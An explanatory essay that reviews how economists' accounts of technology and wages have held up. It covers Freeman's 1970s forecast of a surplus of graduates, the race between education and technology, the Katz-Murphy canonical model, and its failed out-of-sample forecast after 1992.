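# How Economists' Explanations of Technology and Wages Have Held Up

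## What economists have claimed about technology and wages, and how to judge the claims later

Since the 1970s economists have tried to explain how new technology, especially computers, changes what different workers earn. The question became more urgent in the United States after 1980, when college graduates' pay began to rise relative to high-school graduates', and high earners' pay relative to that of middle earners. Technology was an obvious possible cause, and economists offered several accounts of how it might have caused these changes. Decades of data have accumulated since the older accounts appeared, so we can now judge how well they held up. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it comes from one household survey, the Current Population Survey, whose earnings figures go back to the early 1960s.

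### What sets a wage

A wage depends largely on what a worker can do and how many other people can do it. The MIT economist David Autor starts from this premise in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), a review of forty years of research, and adds that employers must also need a person for the task. Waiting on tables takes dexterity, a good eye and common sense, which machines have mostly lacked, but it pays badly because most adults can learn it quickly. Many people once worked full time adding up columns of figures. People can still do this, but no employer would pay them for it now because it no longer requires a person.

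Technology can lower a worker's wage by taking over their main task, or raise it by doing related tasks that make the worker more valuable. Computers can do the latter for statisticians, as power tools can for building crews.

Technology can also affect wages by changing how many people qualify for a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerize forty years ago. Accounting clerks' wages have since risen by 39 percent while their numbers fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their numbers grew by 175 percent. Accounting software automated the filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people now qualify and those who do earn more. Scanners and stock-control systems automated the tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part of an inventory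 clerk's job, and left the counting and stocking, so more people now qualify and they earn less. If only employers' demand for clerks had changed, pay and employment would have moved in the same direction. They moved in opposite directions, as we would expect if the supply of qualified people had changed.

A sharp contrast between two occupations illustrates the claim well but is weak evidence for it. Broader evidence comes from 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) had already set out the model behind this finding, in which the same task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another. For example, proofreading is inexpert work for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant, so proofreading software could help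 the professor and hurt the assistant.

Technology is also never the only influence on wages. Over the same decades, American unions shrank, the minimum wage fell relative to prices, and foreign competition grew. Autor concedes that these changes may account for some of the fall in less-educated workers' pay. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* gives them more weight, and argues that policy choices on labor protections and wage setting explain why American workers without degrees did so much worse than their counterparts abroad. Anyone who attributes a change in pay to technology has to separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

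### How economists measure pay gaps

Most of the claims concern a wage gap. Economists most often use the college wage premium, the difference between the average pay of college graduates and that of high-school graduates. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, put it at about 47 percent in 1961 and 75 percent in 2023, with most of the growth between about 1980 and 2000. When they hold age and race constant, the 2023 figure drops to 71 percent. Comparing medians gives a lower figure still. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings*, the median full-time worker whose highest degree was a bachelor's earned $1,602 a week in the third quarter of 2026, and the median high-school graduate $993, a gap of 61 percent. Because the 75 and 61 percent figures come from different methods, the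 difference between them doesn't show that the premium fell after 2023.

Economists often give these gaps in log points. A log point is one hundredth of a unit of the natural logarithm, and for small changes it is close to one percent. For large gaps the two measures differ more. The natural log of 1,602/993 is 0.48, so the 61 percent gap is 48 log points. Log points are convenient because changes over successive years can be added together, and because a gap is the same size whichever group is the base. College graduates earn 61 percent more than high-school graduates, who earn 38 percent less than college graduates, but the gap is 48 log points either way.

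A pay gap can widen because the people on top gain or because the people below lose, and both happened to American men. According to Autor's figures, between 1979 and 2017 weekly earnings after inflation rose 43 percent for men with a postgraduate degree and 12 percent for men with only a four-year degree, but fell 21 percent for men with only a high-school diploma. Women gained at every level of education, though the least educated gained very little. A theory can therefore predict the premium correctly and still be wrong about whether less-educated workers end up poorer.

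Comparing pay by education also misses a lot, since most pay inequality is between people with the same schooling. To cover the whole range, economists rank all workers by pay and compare points in the ranking. The 90/50 ratio divides the wage at the 90th percentile, which is more than nine in ten workers earn, by the median wage. The 50/10 ratio divides the median by the wage at the 10th percentile. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for late 2026, weekly pay is $2,919 at the 90th percentile, $1,232 at the median and $634 at the 10th percentile, so the 90/50 ratio is 2.37 and the 50/10 ratio is 1.94.

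Judging the claims takes both ratios because inequality has changed differently in the upper and lower halves of the wage distribution. The hourly wages in the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* imply a 90/50 ratio of 1.99 in 1979 and 2.51 in 2025. The 50/10 ratio rose from 1.74 in 1979 to 2.11 in 1987, then fell to 1.76 by 2025. An explanation based on the 1980s, when both ratios rose, needs something more to account for the following decades, when top wages kept pulling away from the middle but bottom wages gained on it.

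### Autor's four paradigms

Autor's review sorts the research into four paradigms, which follow one another roughly in time:

- In the education race, technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers while schools and colleges keep raising the supply, and the college wage premium grows whenever demand gets ahead.
- In task polarization, computers take over work that follows explicit rules, much of it in middle-paid office and factory jobs, and employment shifts toward high-paid and low-paid occupations.
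- In the automation-reinstatement race, machines keep taking tasks from workers while new tasks that need people keep appearing, and demand for labor depends largely on which happens faster.
- In the era of AI uncertainty, machines can learn tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, and economists lose their old guide to what machines cannot do.

He concludes that, over the whole sequence, economists' understanding improved while their traditional optimism about technology eroded. In the usual version of the education race, technology makes some workers more productive and leaves nobody directly worse off. Inequality grows because the gains are uneven, "which is not a terrible problem to have." In task polarization, some people lose outright because a machine now does what they were paid to do. In the automation-reinstatement race, workers as a whole can lose ground to the owners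 of machines. He thinks AI has widened the range of possible outcomes.

Each of the four theories after the first mostly took up a question its predecessor had left open, rather than refuting it. The education race did not explain why technology should favor the educated, and the task account in its basic form treated the set of tasks as fixed. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that the theories are not necessarily exclusive, and that the task account examines the effects of one technology while the education race deals with technology in general. The arrival of a new paradigm is therefore poor evidence that the old one had failed, and better evidence has to come from the data. Autor is also a participant in the history he describes, having co-written the 2003 paper that launched the task account and a good deal of the work since.

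He declined to extend the trend into an even darker forecast, arguing that people shape the future and should not treat it as fate. But the review does contain forecasts, several of them under the heading "Ungrounded speculation." One is that rich countries will be short of workers, not jobs, for about twenty years. He repeats this forecast from a book he wrote with two colleagues.

### Four kinds of claim

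Work on wages often combines explanations and forecasts, and one can hold up when the other fails. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), a paper on statistical method, separates modeling that summarizes data, modeling that tests a causal explanation, and modeling that predicts new observations. For wages, it helps to treat magnitude separately too, because economists who agree that technology mattered often disagree about how much. That makes four kinds of claim: a pattern, a cause, a magnitude and a forecast.

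An invented example shows how to separate the four kinds of claim. Suppose an economist studying a country's pharmacies in 2010 reports that pharmacists earn 50 percent more than their assistants, up from 30 percent in 2000 (the pattern). The economist says that machines for counting and packing pills widened the gap (the cause), that they added 15 of the 20 percentage points (the magnitude), and that the gap will reach 70 percent by 2020 (the forecast).

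The pattern could be wrong. The statistics office might discover that it had left out the assistants' overtime, and that the lead had stayed at 30 percent all along. Even then, the machines may have added 15 points to the lead while a higher minimum wage for assistants took 15 away, and the lead may still reach 70 percent by 2020.

The cause could also be wrong. Suppose pharmacies that never bought a machine show the same widening, and the real reason was a harder licensing exam that kept pharmacists scarce. The pattern is still correct, and the forecast may come true for a reason the economist never thought of. But the magnitude must be wrong, since machines that did nothing cannot have added 15 points. This is the only case where an error in one of the four guarantees an error in another. The magnitude can be wrong even when the cause is right, as it would be if the machines added 4 points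 and the exam 16.

Finally, the forecast could fail even if every claim about 2000 to 2010 is correct, because after 2010 the machines became simple enough for assistants to run alone and the lead shrank.

Whether this economist was right depends on which claim is being judged. The same is true in the real cases, where critics sometimes treat a failed forecast as if it disproved the proposed cause, and defenders treat a well-established pattern as if it proved one.

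### Checking a claim against what came later

Judging an old claim requires knowing what economists said and when, what evidence they had, what later data showed, and what they then revised, dropped or kept.

The date of a claim matters because an explanation of something that has already happened is not a prediction, however well it fits. The main question about the evidence is whether anyone measured the technology. Autor notes that work on the education race usually infers it instead, treating it as a steady rise in demand for graduates that nobody observes directly. The evidence for the pattern can then be very good while the evidence that technology caused it is thin. A revision may be an honest improvement or a way to rescue a theory from a failed prediction, and it is hard to tell which until the revised version has been tested on new data.

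An out-of-sample test, which checks a model against data from outside the period used to estimate it, gives stronger support than a good fit to past data, because economists build their models with the past data in view. Estimation picks the parameters that make the errors smallest, and economists usually revise a model that fits badly. Autor's review includes a chart in which a simple supply-and-demand model tracks the college premium closely from 1963 to 2012. The model contains a time trend that is free to curve, and the regression chose the curve using data from those same fifty years. The close fit is some evidence for the model, but a mistaken model with a flexible trend might have fit nearly as well. Data from later years would provide a stricter test because they played no part in choosing the curve.

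McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that when Bengali and colleagues estimated the same kind of model on data through the late 1990s and projected it forward to 2023, it predicted a premium that was far too high. The actual premium doubled from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000, then stopped growing. The model's good fit up to the 1990s did not indicate that this growth would stop.

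A failed test does not show which part of the model is wrong. Bengali and colleagues conclude that skill-biased technical change (which raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones) slowed down, and that employers found it easier to use high-school graduates in place of college graduates. Once they allow for both, their model fits the data from 1961 to 2023. This model was also fitted to past data, so its test will be how well it predicts the college wage premium after 2023.

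Passing an out-of-sample test would not establish the cause either. The pharmacy forecast could have come true because of the licensing exam. Such a test mainly shows whether forecasts are accurate and whether magnitudes estimated in one period hold in another. To identify the cause, economists need a different comparison, like the one with the pharmacies that never bought a machine.

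## The 1970s forecast of a lasting surplus of graduates

The college wage premium rose through the 1950s and 1960s but fell in the early 1970s, and American newspapers ran stories about taxi drivers with doctorates. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argued in *The Overeducated American* (1976) that the premium had fallen because the supply of graduates had grown faster than employers' demand for them, and that a degree would remain a poor investment for years.

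### The fall in graduates' pay

Much of the evidence concerned young men. Freeman (1981), in *Implications of the Changing U.S. Labor Market for Higher Education*, extended the figures to 1978. Among men aged 25 to 34 who worked full time all year, college graduates earned 39 percent more than high-school graduates in 1969 but only 16 percent more in 1974. A change in how the Census Bureau filled in missing incomes raises the 1974 figure to 20 percent. Under the new method, the premium had barely recovered by 1978, when it was 22 percent.

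High-school graduates had not gained from this. When part-time workers are included, the average income of young male college graduates fell by 15 percent after inflation between 1969 and 1978, and that of young male high-school graduates fell by 6.5 percent. The cost of college hardly changed, so the return to a degree (the yearly yield on tuition and the pay students give up) fell from about 11 percent to 7 percent.

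Graduates also had more trouble finding the jobs they had trained for. Between 1962 and 1968, the number of graduates in professional jobs grew by 73 for every 100 graduates who joined the labor force. Between 1969 and 1976, it grew by 46. Pay fell more in some fields than in others. From 1970 to 1975, starting pay after inflation fell by 20 percent for men with humanities and social science degrees but by only 7 percent for engineers.

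Rumberger (1980), in *The Economic Decline of College Graduates*, did not accept even this pattern. He compared average weekly earnings in 1969 and 1975 and found that male college graduates' pay had not fallen relative to that of high-school graduates. But he agreed that the college graduates' jobs were making less use of their education.

### Why the market swings

Time's *Slim Pickings for the Class of '76* summarized Freeman's explanation shortly before the book came out. In the 1950s and 1960s, industry and government had wanted all the graduates they could get. Then the baby-boom generation began to graduate, just as government-sponsored research slowed and falling birth rates reduced the need for teachers. Time added that the number of degrees awarded each year had nearly doubled in a decade, while professional, technical and managerial jobs had grown by just over a third. This overstates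 the mismatch, because it compares growth in the number of new graduates each year with growth in the total number of jobs.

Freeman also had a more general explanation for why markets for graduates swing between shortage and surplus. Economists call it the cobweb model, after the path it traces on a supply-and-demand diagram. Students choose a field based on what its graduates earn today, but they graduate about four years later, along with everyone else who responded to the same salaries. High pay therefore leads to a glut, which lowers pay and puts students off, leading to a shortage about four years after that.

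Suppose a country trains 40,000 engineers a year, and their starting salary is $60,000. Demand then rises permanently. Employers will now pay $72,000 if there are still 40,000 new engineers a year, and $1,000 less for every additional 1,000. Each $1,000 in starting salary above $60,000 attracts another 500 students into engineering.

| Years after demand rises | New engineers per year | Starting salary |
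|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 40,000 | $72,000 |
| 5–8 | 46,000 | $66,000 |
| 9–12 | 43,000 | $69,000 |
| 13–16 | 44,500 | $67,500 |

For four years the number of new engineers cannot change, so the rise in demand only raises pay. In year 5 the students who enrolled at $72,000 start to graduate. There are 6,000 more of them than before, and the salary drops to $66,000. Fewer students enroll at that salary, so four years later there are too few engineers again. The market would balance at 44,000 engineers earning $68,000. It keeps overshooting that point, but by half as much each time, because a $1,000 raise attracts only 500 more students, and their arrival lowers the salary by only $500. If a $1,000 raise attracted more than 1,000 students, the swings would grow. The cycle depends on students not foreseeing the glut, since fewer would have enrolled if they had expected to earn $66,000 in year 5.

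Freeman had good evidence that students respond to pay. The share of new male high-school graduates who went straight to college fell from 60 percent in 1969 to 49 percent in 1974. Freeman reports that the end of the Vietnam draft does not account for this drop, even though men no longer needed to be students to put off military service. First-year engineering enrollment fell in 1973 to its lowest level since 1949, then rose by about 50,000 in six years.

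Freeman's most impressive result was a forecast of physics doctorates. His 1975 model of student choices predicted 786 of them for 1979–80, while three forecasts that extended past trends ranged from 2,492 to 3,350. The actual number was 885, or 843 after an adjustment for the growing share of foreign students. This was an out-of-sample test of what students would do, but not of what employers would pay.

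In the cobweb model, low pay soon reduces the supply of graduates, so a surplus does not last on its own. Freeman expected this one to last longer because the baby boom would keep sending large classes through college. According to Time, he thought the mismatch would worsen until the mid-1980s, about ten years away, and then ease as the college-age population shrank.

### Too many graduates, or too many young people?

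Smith and Welch (1978), in *The overeducated American?*, a review of the book, pointed out that experienced graduates had not lost ground. A general surplus of graduates should have lowered the pay of 45-year-old graduates too. They thought that an unusually large generation was crowding into entry-level jobs, and that the data showed "an overcrowded new entrant and not an overeducated American." Welch (1979), in *Effects of Cohort Size on Earnings*, found that as the share of young workers rose, their pay fell relative to that of older workers with the same schooling. Pay gaps between schooling groups changed little by comparison. Welch also found that the pay loss from belonging to a large generation shrank over a career but never quite disappeared.

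The two accounts had different implications for a student considering college in 1978. If crowding was the problem, college was still worth the money because graduates would make up most of the loss as they got older, but if there were too many graduates, they would stay behind. Freeman responded in 1981 with three studies that had followed the graduates of the early 1970s. None found them catching up, and in one their earnings had grown about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than those of high-school graduates.

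Census data support Smith and Welch's view that young graduates lost the most. In *Movements in the Earnings-Schooling Relationship 1940-1988*, Coleman (1991) estimated that the premium for white men in their first five years of work fell from 64 percent in 1970 to 38 percent in 1980. For those with 21 to 25 years' experience, it fell only from 53 to 50 percent. Young graduates also eventually caught up. In the Current Population Survey, the premium for white men in their first five years of work was 42 percent in 1980. By 1988 it was 58 percent for men with 11 to 15 years' experience, who were roughly the same generation. But demand for graduates had probably risen by then, so their recovery doesn't settle who was right.

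Australia does not fit the crowding explanation well, because the pay advantage of graduates aged 45 to 54 fell more than that of younger graduates. In figures that Freeman collected for the OECD, a group of rich countries, the older graduates earned 2.46 times as much as workers without degrees in 1969 and 1.65 times as much in 1979.

### Freeman's forecast in 1981

The Australian figures come from Freeman (1981), in *The Changing Economic Value of Higher Education in Developed Economies*, which found that graduates had lost ground in most of the rich world. In Italy, for example, they went from earning 2.07 times as much as secondary-school graduates in 1967 to 1.33 times as much in 1979. Freeman explained the falls with a small model:

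W = (x − s) / (ε + σ)

W is the yearly percentage change in graduates' relative pay. Employers' relative demand for graduates grows by x percent a year, and the relative supply of graduates grows by s percent a year for reasons other than current pay. ε is how strongly supply responds to pay, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily employers replace one kind of worker with another when relative pay changes.

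How much the supply of graduates affects their relative pay depends on σ. Around 1970, several economists had estimated σ at 8 or far higher. At 8, doubling the relative number of graduates would lower their relative pay by only about 13 percent. By the mid-1970s, better data had brought most estimates down to between 1 and 2. Freeman used 2 for σ and 1.5 for ε, with supply growing by 4 percent a year and demand by 1 percent. The formula then gives −3/3.5, a fall of about 0.9 percent a year, which roughly matches the fall in most of the countries. He claimed only that this made his explanation "not grotesquely out of line." He also checked whether unions might have narrowed the gap by raising manual workers' wages, and found that in the United States they could account for at most 2.5 points of a fall of 14 to 20.

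He knew least about demand. The 1 percent was his own estimate for the United States, and he admitted that it was hard to predict how technology would shift demand. He relied on other people's forecasts, which suggested "no extraordinary change in relative demands." His forecast therefore depended mainly on supply, which was about to grow more slowly. He expected some recovery in the 1980s, but not enough to restore the pay gaps of the years before 1970. Older findings that the return to college tended to be lower in richer countries, and that professionals' pay had been falling relative to other workers' over the long run, supported this forecast.

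Freeman mentions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and others were also predicting large surpluses of graduates, after many years when forecasters had usually predicted shortages. According to Education Week (1990), the Bureau expected in August 1981 that professional, technical and managerial jobs would make up only 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990.

### What happened after 1980

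McKay reports that the premium rose from about 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000. Young men's premium passed its old peak well before 2000. For white men in their first five years of work, Coleman estimated a premium of 80 percent in 1988, compared with 64 percent in 1970. The 1988 figure comes from a different survey, but the gap is too wide for the difference in surveys to matter much. The differentials that Freeman had not expected to see again returned within seven years.

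Bishop (1993), in *Overeducation*, nevertheless credits Freeman with a good forecasting record, because the 1976 book correctly predicted that the college premium would keep falling in the 1970s and rise in the 1980s. That credit is fair for the direction of the changes, so it is too harsh to say, as the usual summary does, that Freeman announced the end of the premium and was promptly refuted. But he was wrong about the size of the rise and mostly wrong about its cause.

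His own formula shows how far off the demand figure was. A rise from 39 to 79 percent in twenty years is about 1.3 log points a year. With Freeman's values for ε and σ, that requires demand to outgrow supply by about 4.4 percent a year. He had demand growing by 1 percent, so supply would have had to shrink by more than 3 percent a year for the same rise. Instead, Bishop reports that graduates' share of the American working-age population grew by 3.3 percent a year over the 1970s and 1980s. Employers must have wanted far more graduates than anyone had projected, and many economists later gave computers as the reason.

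The arrival of a smaller generation can't explain the upturn either. The demographer Richard Easterlin, who tied young people's fortunes to the size of their generation, predicted in 1978 that young men's wages would start rising by 1984. Ruggles (2026) shows in *The pig in the python* that they kept falling, with an interruption in the 1990s, to a low in 2015 that was 25 percent below their 1973 level after inflation. A shortage of young workers should have raised young men's pay in general, but the typical young man's pay fell while graduates' pay rose relative to everyone else's.

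The supply half of Freeman's analysis has held up much better. Students did respond to pay, and with σ near 2, a large enough increase in graduates does lower their relative pay. Economists who later explained the reversal as a race between education and technology kept this half of the analysis but replaced his slow growth in demand with fast growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics misjudged demand for graduates more than once. Bishop says that in 1970 it predicted a balanced market for the coming decade, but a surplus followed, and in 1980 it predicted a surplus, but a shortage followed. He was a persistent critic of the Bureau, but its record is hard to defend. *Is a Skills Shortage Coming?*, a review of its projections, found that it consistently underpredicted the growth of skilled jobs. Professional, technical and managerial work accounted for 64 percent of employment growth between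 1986 and 1991. Bishop blames a method that assigned each occupation a fixed amount of schooling, even though employers raised their hiring standards. He also notes that the gap between supply and demand is a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in either growth rate can turn a shortage into a surplus.

Others made similar predictions before and after Freeman. In 1949 the economist Seymour Harris warned that a large share of students would be "doomed to disappointment after graduation," but over the next two decades the premium for graduates in their first ten years of work rose from 45 to 76 percent. In *The future of jobs for college graduates*, Shelley (1992) used the Bureau's projections to forecast that new graduates would face a more competitive market through 2005 than they had in the 1980s. The premium kept rising for most of the following decade.

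## The race between education and technology

Economists explained the rise in the premium after 1980 with an idea from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. In the Netherlands, the pay of workers with more than a high-school education had risen for decades, even though the enormous growth in their numbers would normally have lowered it. In *Substitution of Graduate by Other Labour*, Tinbergen (1974) argued that technology had been raising demand for these workers at the same time, so that education and technology were in a race. As Autor notes in his review, no amount of education is ever enough in such a race. A country has to keep educating each generation more than the last just to stop the pay gap from widening.

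### From the race to an equation

Economists now call the mathematical version of the race the canonical model. It has two kinds of worker. H is the hours that college graduates work, and L is the hours that high-school graduates work. Technology sets how productive each hour is, a for college graduates and b for high-school graduates. The economy's output is

Y = [(aH)^r + (bL)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

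As in Freeman's model, σ is the elasticity of substitution. If it were infinite, r would equal 1 and output would be aH + bL. Employers could then always replace one graduate with a/b high-school graduates, and relative pay would not depend on how many graduates there were. The lower σ is, the more employers need both kinds of worker, and the less they gain from one more graduate when they already have plenty.

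In a competitive market, employers pay each kind of worker what one more hour of their work adds to output. Differentiating Y with respect to H and L gives the two wages, and dividing one by the other gives graduates' relative pay, P:

P = (a/b)^r × (H/L)^(−1/σ)

Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

ln P = r ln(a/b) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

The first term is technology's side of the race and the second is education's. A 1 percent rise in the relative number of graduates lowers their relative pay by about 1/σ percent. Technology that makes graduates more productive raises their relative pay if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1, because employers then need only so many graduates for each high-school graduate, and more productive graduates can do that work in fewer hours. Autor (2018), in *Comment on "Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium"*, puts most estimates of σ between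 1.4 and 2.

Since nobody observes a/b directly, economists assume that technology adds the same amount, g, to ln P every year:

ln P = constant + g × year − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

They can then estimate g and σ from just two series, the relative pay and relative number of graduates. But g includes the effect of anything that steadily favors graduates, such as the decline of unions, so calling it technology is an interpretation.

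### Katz and Murphy's estimate

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, estimated this equation on 25 years of the Current Population Survey, with data on about 1.4 million workers. To fit everyone into two groups, they looked at whose wages moved with whose. A worker with some college, for example, counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. They found:

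ln P = constant + 0.033 × year − 0.709 ln(H/L)

So σ is 1/0.709, or 1.41. With no change in the relative number of graduates, the premium would rise by 3.3 log points a year.

Suppose that in a country with these values, college graduates start out earning 50 percent more than high-school graduates, a premium of 41 log points, and their number relative to high-school graduates then doubles. Doubling is a rise of 69 log points, so the extra supply lowers the premium by 0.709 × 69 = 49 log points. The net change in the premium also depends on how long the doubling takes.

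| Years taken to double | Effect of demand (log points) | Effect of supply (log points) | Premium at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +33 | −49 | 28 percent |
| 15 | +50 | −49 | about 50 percent |
| 20 | +66 | −49 | 78 percent |

The country has to double its number of graduates relative to other workers every 15 years to keep the graduate wage premium at 50 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, were 4 and demand still added 3.3 log points a year to the premium, the premium would rise to 75 percent over ten years even if the relative number of graduates doubled in that time.

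The relative supply of college labor in the United States grew by about 4.5 percent a year over the whole period, nearly tripling, but it grew more slowly before 1971, faster in the 1970s, and more slowly again in the 1980s. The premium rose, fell and rose again, as the equation implies. The same steady growth in demand could therefore explain both the fall Freeman had seen and the rise he had not expected. Katz and Murphy also considered whether the graduates themselves had changed, with weaker students earning degrees in the 1970s. They rejected this explanation because the premium had moved in much the same way for people of the same generation, whose schooling was already complete.

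The equation explained 52 percent of the variation in the premium and fit poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of a value for σ that came from 25 observations, each closely related to the one before, so they also chose values for σ and calculated how demand must have changed under each. Demand grew fairly steadily if σ was between 0.5 and 1, but slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s if σ was moderate or high. The same data therefore fit two explanations, fluctuating supply and a technological revolution in the 1980s. The regression result supports the first because σ was estimated by assuming that demand grew steadily, so the estimate is not independent evidence that it did.

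Katz and Murphy also had some direct evidence about demand. Employment had shifted toward industries and occupations that use many graduates, and these shifts explained about a third of the growth in demand that the model required. Most of the rest occurred within narrowly defined sectors, where employers hired a larger share of graduates even when graduates were becoming more expensive. Katz and Murphy thought technology was the likely reason, though they had not measured it.

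### A century of the premium

Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, extended the account back to 1915 using an Iowa census that recorded both schooling and earnings. The college premium fell sharply between 1915 and 1950, fluctuated until 1980, and then rose, returning to its 1915 level by 2005. They attribute much of the long narrowing of pay gaps to the spread of high schools from about 1910, though wage controls and strong unions in the 1940s also contributed. They attribute much of the rise after 1980 to slower growth in the number of graduates.

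Goldin and Katz also tested an explanation that the economist Paul Douglas gave in the 1920s for why clerks were losing their pay advantage over manual workers. Douglas attributed the change partly to office machinery, which he said reduced the skill that clerical work required. Goldin and Katz found that pay had fallen almost as much in white-collar occupations where technology had changed little. They concluded that the growing supply of educated workers mattered far more.

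In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (2020), Autor, Goldin and Katz updated the account to 2017 and estimated σ at 1.62. The table gives their figures in log points a year. Demand growth is the rate at which the relative supply of graduates would have had to grow to keep the premium constant.

| Period | College wage premium | Relative supply of graduates | Implied relative demand |
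|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1939–1959 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1959–1979 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 1979–1999 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The college wage premium grew 0.94 log points a year faster after 1979 than between 1939 and 1979. Slower growth in the supply of graduates accounts for 62 percent of the difference, and faster growth in demand for them accounts for 38 percent. Technology was already raising demand before 1979, but after 1979 supply stopped keeping up. The usual story, in which computers suddenly made graduates more valuable, therefore overstates technology's role in the change.

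The century-long fit is weaker evidence than it seems, even though the equation accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the premium. Only four of the 59 observations come from before 1963. The demand column is also a residual, which Autor and his colleagues calculated from the other two columns and their estimate of σ. And the regression lets the demand trend change twice, so that demand adds about 1.0 log point a year to the premium before 1959, 2.6 between 1959 and 1992, and 1.7 after that.

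Technology has not always favored skill. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, point out that nineteenth-century factories often replaced skilled artisans with low-skilled workers. The canonical model can describe such a period with a negative g, but it does not explain why g would be positive in one century and negative in another.

### The failed forecast after 1992

The best test of the model is in Autor's 2018 comment on a study by the Federal Reserve economist Robert Valletta, who examined why the premium had flattened. Autor first estimated the equation on data up to 1992 and got a demand trend of 2.8 log points a year and a σ of 1.59, both close to Katz and Murphy's values. He then projected the premium to 2012.

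Autor used the actual number of graduates in each year after 1992, which makes this an easier test of the model than an ordinary forecast. Freeman had to guess how many students would enroll, but Autor's projection could fail only if demand or σ had changed or the model had been wrong from the start.

Autor's estimates predict that the premium would rise by 30.4 log points over twenty years, but it rose by 11.6. In percentage terms, the pay of graduates relative to other workers should have risen by 36 percent, but it rose by 12 percent. The prediction can be roughly reproduced by hand. Demand growth of 2.8 log points a year adds 56 log points to the premium over twenty years. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 1.8 log points a year until 2004 and 2.6 a year after that, or 42 in total. Dividing this by 1.59 gives a reduction of about 27 log points, which leaves a rise of 29. The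 difference from 30.4 is due to rounding.

The model correctly predicted that the premium would rise. Katz and Murphy's estimates, based on data ending in 1987, also tracked it well for another five years before going wrong. Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, show that this failure does not depend on where the estimation period ends. Using only data up to 1987, they predicted a rise of 25 log points between 1992 and 2008, but the actual rise was 12.

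Estimating the equation on the whole period from 1963 to 2012 hides the failure. The equation then accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the premium, far more than Katz and Murphy's did, partly because the premium mostly rose after 1980 and any upward trend fits a rising series. But the estimated demand trend drops to 1.5 log points a year, and σ rises to 3.31, more than double Katz and Murphy's estimate. Because the equation assumes a single straight trend, the slow years after 1992 lower the estimate of demand growth for every year, including the 1970s. The equation would then predict too deep a fall in the premium in the 1970s unless supply mattered less, so the estimate of σ goes up. The higher estimate need not mean that employers had found it easier to replace graduates.

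### The repair

The economists David Card and John DiNardo pointed out the discrepancy in 2002. Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney responded in 2008 by letting the demand trend change in 1992. Goldin and Katz's book and a later paper by Autor let the trend change gradually instead. Either adjustment largely restores the fit and, according to Acemoglu and Autor, brings σ back to between 1.6 and 1.8. With the 1992 break, demand adds 2.8 log points a year to the premium before 1992 and 1.84 afterward.

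Autor, who had made both repairs, calls this "simple reverse engineering." He and others had added the flexibility "because the data demanded it, not because the theory suggested it." The theory does not explain why demand would slow in the 1990s, when businesses were rapidly buying computers. It also does not predict when the trend will change again, which anyone forecasting with the repaired model would need to know.

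Autor's best argument for keeping the model comes from the years before the break. If σ is 1.59, we can subtract the effect of supply from the premium in each year and infer how demand changed. From 1963 to 1992, the result is almost a straight line, even though the premium rose, fell and rose again. He says that nothing in the method guarantees this, which is a slight overstatement, because the regression sets σ to make the line as straight as possible over those same years. Still, adjusting a single number could not straighten every series, and the supply of graduates clearly explains much of the premium's movement in those three decades.

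### The men whose pay fell

The canonical model also predicts that any improvement in technology raises the level of everyone's wages, and this prediction failed sooner. In the model, when college graduates become more productive, total output grows and the work of high-school graduates becomes scarcer relative to output, so their wages rise too.

Under this production function, a 1 percent rise in college graduates' productivity raises high-school graduates' wages by a percentage equal to college graduates' share of total pay divided by σ. Suppose σ is 1.41 and college graduates receive 40 percent of all pay. Then a 10 percent rise in their productivity widens the wage gap but raises both groups' wages, by about 5.7 percent for college graduates and 2.8 percent for high-school graduates.

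Autor's review reports that the weekly earnings of American men without four-year degrees fell between 1979 and 2017, after adjusting for inflation. They fell by 10 percent for men who had attended college without completing a four-year degree, 21 percent for high-school graduates, and 25 percent for men who had not finished high school. Most of the decline came early. According to Acemoglu and Autor, the pay of high-school dropouts fell by 20 log points between 1979 and 1992, and that of the other two groups fell by 12. Pay for all three groups recovered somewhat between 1993 and 2003 but never returned to its 1980 level.

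In the model, high-school graduates' pay can fall only if they become more plentiful relative to other workers or if technology goes backward. People with a high-school education or less worked over 75 percent of all hours in 1963 and under 40 percent in 2017. This decline should have raised their pay even without new technology. It is also hard to believe that technology went backward in the 1980s.

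Katz and Murphy's own figures already showed the problem. Between 1979 and 1987, the real pay of male high-school graduates in their first five years of work fell by 20 log points, while that of young male college graduates rose by 11. Researchers kept using the model for years anyway, perhaps because most were studying the college premium, which depends only on relative pay.

Unions, the minimum wage and foreign competition were also changing, so the fall in these men's pay doesn't prove that technology hurt them. Pay for women without degrees rose over the same period, which complicates any explanation based on schooling alone. The canonical model treats men and women with the same schooling as the same kind of labor, so it cannot explain why their pay moved in opposite directions.

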